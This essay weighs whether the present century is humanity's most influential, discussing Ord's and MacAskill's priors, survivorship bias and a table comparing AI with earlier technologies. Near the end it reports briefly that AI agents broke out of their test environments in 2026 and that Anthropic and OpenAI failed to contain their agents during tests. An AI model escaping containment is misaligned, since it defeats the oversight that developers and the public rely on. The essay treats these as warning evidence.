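To put a number on this, Ord used a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If something has not happened in n periods, and nothing else is known about it, the chance of it happening in the next is 1/(n + 2). Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance for this century is roughly 1 in 2,000. Ord thinks counting lives makes more sense than counting years. He estimated that about a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, which raises the chance to about 5 percent, or half that on a slightly different version of the rule.

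MacAskill objected that the rule gives absurd answers to similar questions. Under it, the first human should have been 50 percent sure that she was the strongest person who would ever live, even if she expected billions of descendants. The answer also depends on when the counting starts, since counting from the first mammals gives a very different value of n than counting from the first factories. And the rule implies that the decisive event has almost certainly happened already.

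Ord accepted that this last point counts against his prior, but he didn't think it was fatal. He would not use the rule for strength, because one strong person doesn't prevent a stronger one later. He also argued that MacAskill's prior is itself fishy. It implies almost no chance of extinction or permanent lock-in in the next century, and it reaches this reassuring result by first assuming that civilisation will last a very long time.

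The philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, makes this objection more exact. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that this century is the last and a 90 percent chance that a million more follow. The expected number of centuries is about 900,000, so it is tempting to put the prior at one in 900,000. But the correct method is to work out the chance in each case and then average:

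0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (1/1,000,000) ≈ 10 percent

Nearly all of that 10 percent comes from the case in which nobody lives after us. MacAskill's definition excludes this case because it requires the hinge to come early in a vast future. Mogensen finds that odd, because under it anyone who knew they lived at the hinge would have no reason to worry about extinction.

MacAskill considers economic growth the best argument against his view, and he concedes a good deal to it. If there is even a 10 percent chance that the most influential time falls in a period of unusually fast growth, there is at least a 10 percent chance that it falls within the 10,000 years around us. Spread evenly over those hundred centuries, that gives each a 1 in 1,000 chance, a thousand times the prior he started with. With this higher prior, evidence that would have left the claim at 0.1 percent in the table above brings it to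 50 percent. In 2019 he put his own belief in the claim at between 0.1 and 1 percent, and called these figures made-up and unstable.

MacAskill has another argument that doesn't depend on priors. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and didn't know about most of the dangers we know about now. Such a person would have done better to leave money to us than to try to improve the distant future directly. If knowledge keeps growing, people in 2400 will probably be better placed than we are. Mogensen doubts that the trend is so clear, since earlier people can affect later ones but later people can't affect earlier ones. But MacAskill is surely right that much of what we believe about AI will look foolish in a few centuries.

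He concluded that philanthropists may do more good by waiting if a later century will be more influential, because money that earns 5 percent a year grows 17,000-fold in 200 years. A government can't wait like that when a company will release a model next month. It can require a safety test without believing that this is the most influential of a million centuries, just as the US Congress could pass the drug law in 1962 without believing that.

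MacAskill's later work fits this reading. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, he and Fin Moorhouse expect AI to force people to make important, hard-to-reverse decisions in rapid succession, such as who may own resources in space and what rights digital minds should have. These decisions could have very long-lasting effects without being the most influential ever. Such choices are also not unique to AI, since the carbon dioxide people release this century will still be affecting the climate thousands of years from now.

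### Whether every generation thinks itself special

In the third century BC, the Chinese official Li Si urged the king of Qin to conquer the rival states at once, calling the opportunity "the one moment in 10,000 ages". MacAskill cites this as an example of how easily people exaggerate the importance of their own time. But the king took the advice and had unified China by 221 BC. His dynasty collapsed about fifteen years later, but the idea of a single Chinese state survives today. John Adams, the second American president, thought his country's new institutions would "not wholly wear out for thousands of years". They have survived well so far, but it is too early to know whether he was right.

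Claims like these affect how much weight our own impressions deserve. MacAskill supposed that one ordinary century in a hundred would give its inhabitants strong-looking evidence that they lived at the hinge. Our evidence could then raise the odds that we live at the hinge by a factor of at most 100. He considers that factor generous, since people could have felt the same during the rise of Christianity, the Reformation or the two world wars. If one ordinary century in five gave such evidence, the factor would be at most 5, and a prior of 1 in 1,000 would rise to only about 0.5 percent.

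However, some of those earlier periods really were turning points. The founders of the major religions shaped what billions of people believed for centuries. If we count the claims made in such periods as correct rather than as false alarms, we have less reason to distrust our own impressions. Turning points would also seem fairly common, which is a reason to doubt that this one is unique but not a reason to take it less seriously.

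Memory also distorts the record, because failed predictions make good stories, while warnings that people heeded, such as the one about the ozone layer, leave no disaster to remember. MacAskill lists technologies whose dangers people seem to have overrated, including trains, bicycles and nuclear power, but he admits that these are anecdotes and that he would like to see a proper count. It would be just as easy to list products whose dangers people underrated, such as leaded petrol, CFCs and thalidomide, which manufacturers sold as safe. Nobody has counted both the overrated and the underrated dangers, so very little evidence supports the usual claim that such fears turn out to be exaggerated.

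Humanity's survival of every past technology is weak evidence that it will survive the next one, because only survivors can look back at the record. Imagine 1,000 planets like ours that each invent three technologies in turn, each with a 30 percent chance of killing everyone. About 343 planets would survive all three. The people on each of them would see three frightening inventions and no extinctions, and might well conclude that the pessimists are always wrong. They would see the same record if the risk had been one in a million. Philosophers disagree, though, about whether survivors can learn anything from having survived.

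This point, however, gives no reason to think that AI is dangerous, and it applies fully only to disasters that leave no witnesses. If technologies often came close to killing everyone, we should also see many that killed a tenth of humanity, and we don't. Near misses, such as the false missile warning of 1983 and the AI agents that broke out of their test environments in 2026, also leave records, and those records are much better evidence than our survival alone.

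A milder version of the same mistake affects histories of disasters that some people survived. Makrehchi lists seven past upheavals, from the invention of writing to the internet, and argues that societies absorbed each one into new institutions. One is the Columbian exchange, the movement of people, crops and diseases between Europe and the Americas after 1492. European states absorbed it, but it killed most of the native population of the Americas, and the Aztec and Inca states did not survive.

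### AI beside earlier technologies

The claim that AI is unlike any earlier technology is the easiest of the three to check, because earlier technologies have a history. Hatz found that even quite different technologies can be worth comparing. The table covers features that made earlier technologies easier or harder to oversee.

| Technology | Speed of improvement | Ease of detection | Who controls it | Reversibility | Does it improve itself? |
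|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic engineering | Fast; ten years from the first molecules to insulin on sale | Hard; a secret laboratory can be small | A few grant-funded scientists at first, thousands of laboratories now | Nobody can recall a microbe that spreads | No, though organisms copy themselves |
| Medicines | Slow; years for each new drug | Easy for drugs on sale, hard for subtle side effects | Companies, with a regulator's approval | Companies can withdraw a drug, but injuries remain | No |
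| Cars | Slow; Ford sold the Model T for 19 years | Easy | Manufacturers and millions of drivers | Slow, because cities depend on them | No |
| Nuclear weapons | Bombs became several hundred times more powerful in seven years, then levelled off | Tests are easy to detect, secret programmes harder | Nine governments | Governments can dismantle bombs but not erase the knowledge | No |
| Electricity | Gradual, over decades | Easy | Utilities and their customers | Very hard, because everything depends on it | Only by powering engineers' tools |
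| CFCs | Hardly any | Easy, from air samples | A few dozen companies | Production stopped within years, but the ozone layer needs decades | No |
| Frontier AI | METR's time horizons double about every 3.6 months | Large data centres are visible, copies and uses are not | A few companies, and anyone who has a model's weights | Developers can switch off their own copies but not downloaded ones | Partly, with people still in charge |

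Most of the entries for AI have a precedent. CFCs also had few producers, electricity spread just as widely, and an escaped microbe is as hard to recall as a downloaded model. Bombs also improved very fast, but their improvement soon levelled off, and AI's has not yet.

AI's new combination of features is weak evidence that it is a unique turning point. A table with five columns and three possible entries in each allows 243 combinations, so any seven technologies would probably all differ. Identifying which methods of oversight each feature makes ineffective is more useful. Air samples exposed illegal CFC production, a recall ended most exposure to thalidomide, and cars changed slowly enough that old crash data still applied to new ones. None of these methods works on a powerful model whose weights are on thousands of private computers.

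They work much better on a model that its developer keeps to itself, so the best closed models are more like medicines than microbes. This difference may not last long for any particular ability, because downloadable models are only months behind the closed ones.

Recursive self-improvement has the weakest precedents among earlier technologies. An AI that did all the research on its successors would differ from everything else in the table, but no company has built one yet.

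Makrehchi suggests five tests of whether AI is still following the normal path of a new technology. The tests are whether simple trends still predict its performance, whether it improves itself without human oversight, whether audits reduce harm, whether chips, energy and data still limit it, and whether workers and laws can adapt within years. AI currently looks fairly normal on most of them. Companies are short of memory chips and grid connections, people still direct the research, and most firms are adopting AI slowly. Models are still improving, as trends predict, but recently they have improved faster than predicted. The evidence on audits is the most worrying, because METR saw only what Anthropic let it see, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI managed to contain its agents during tests.
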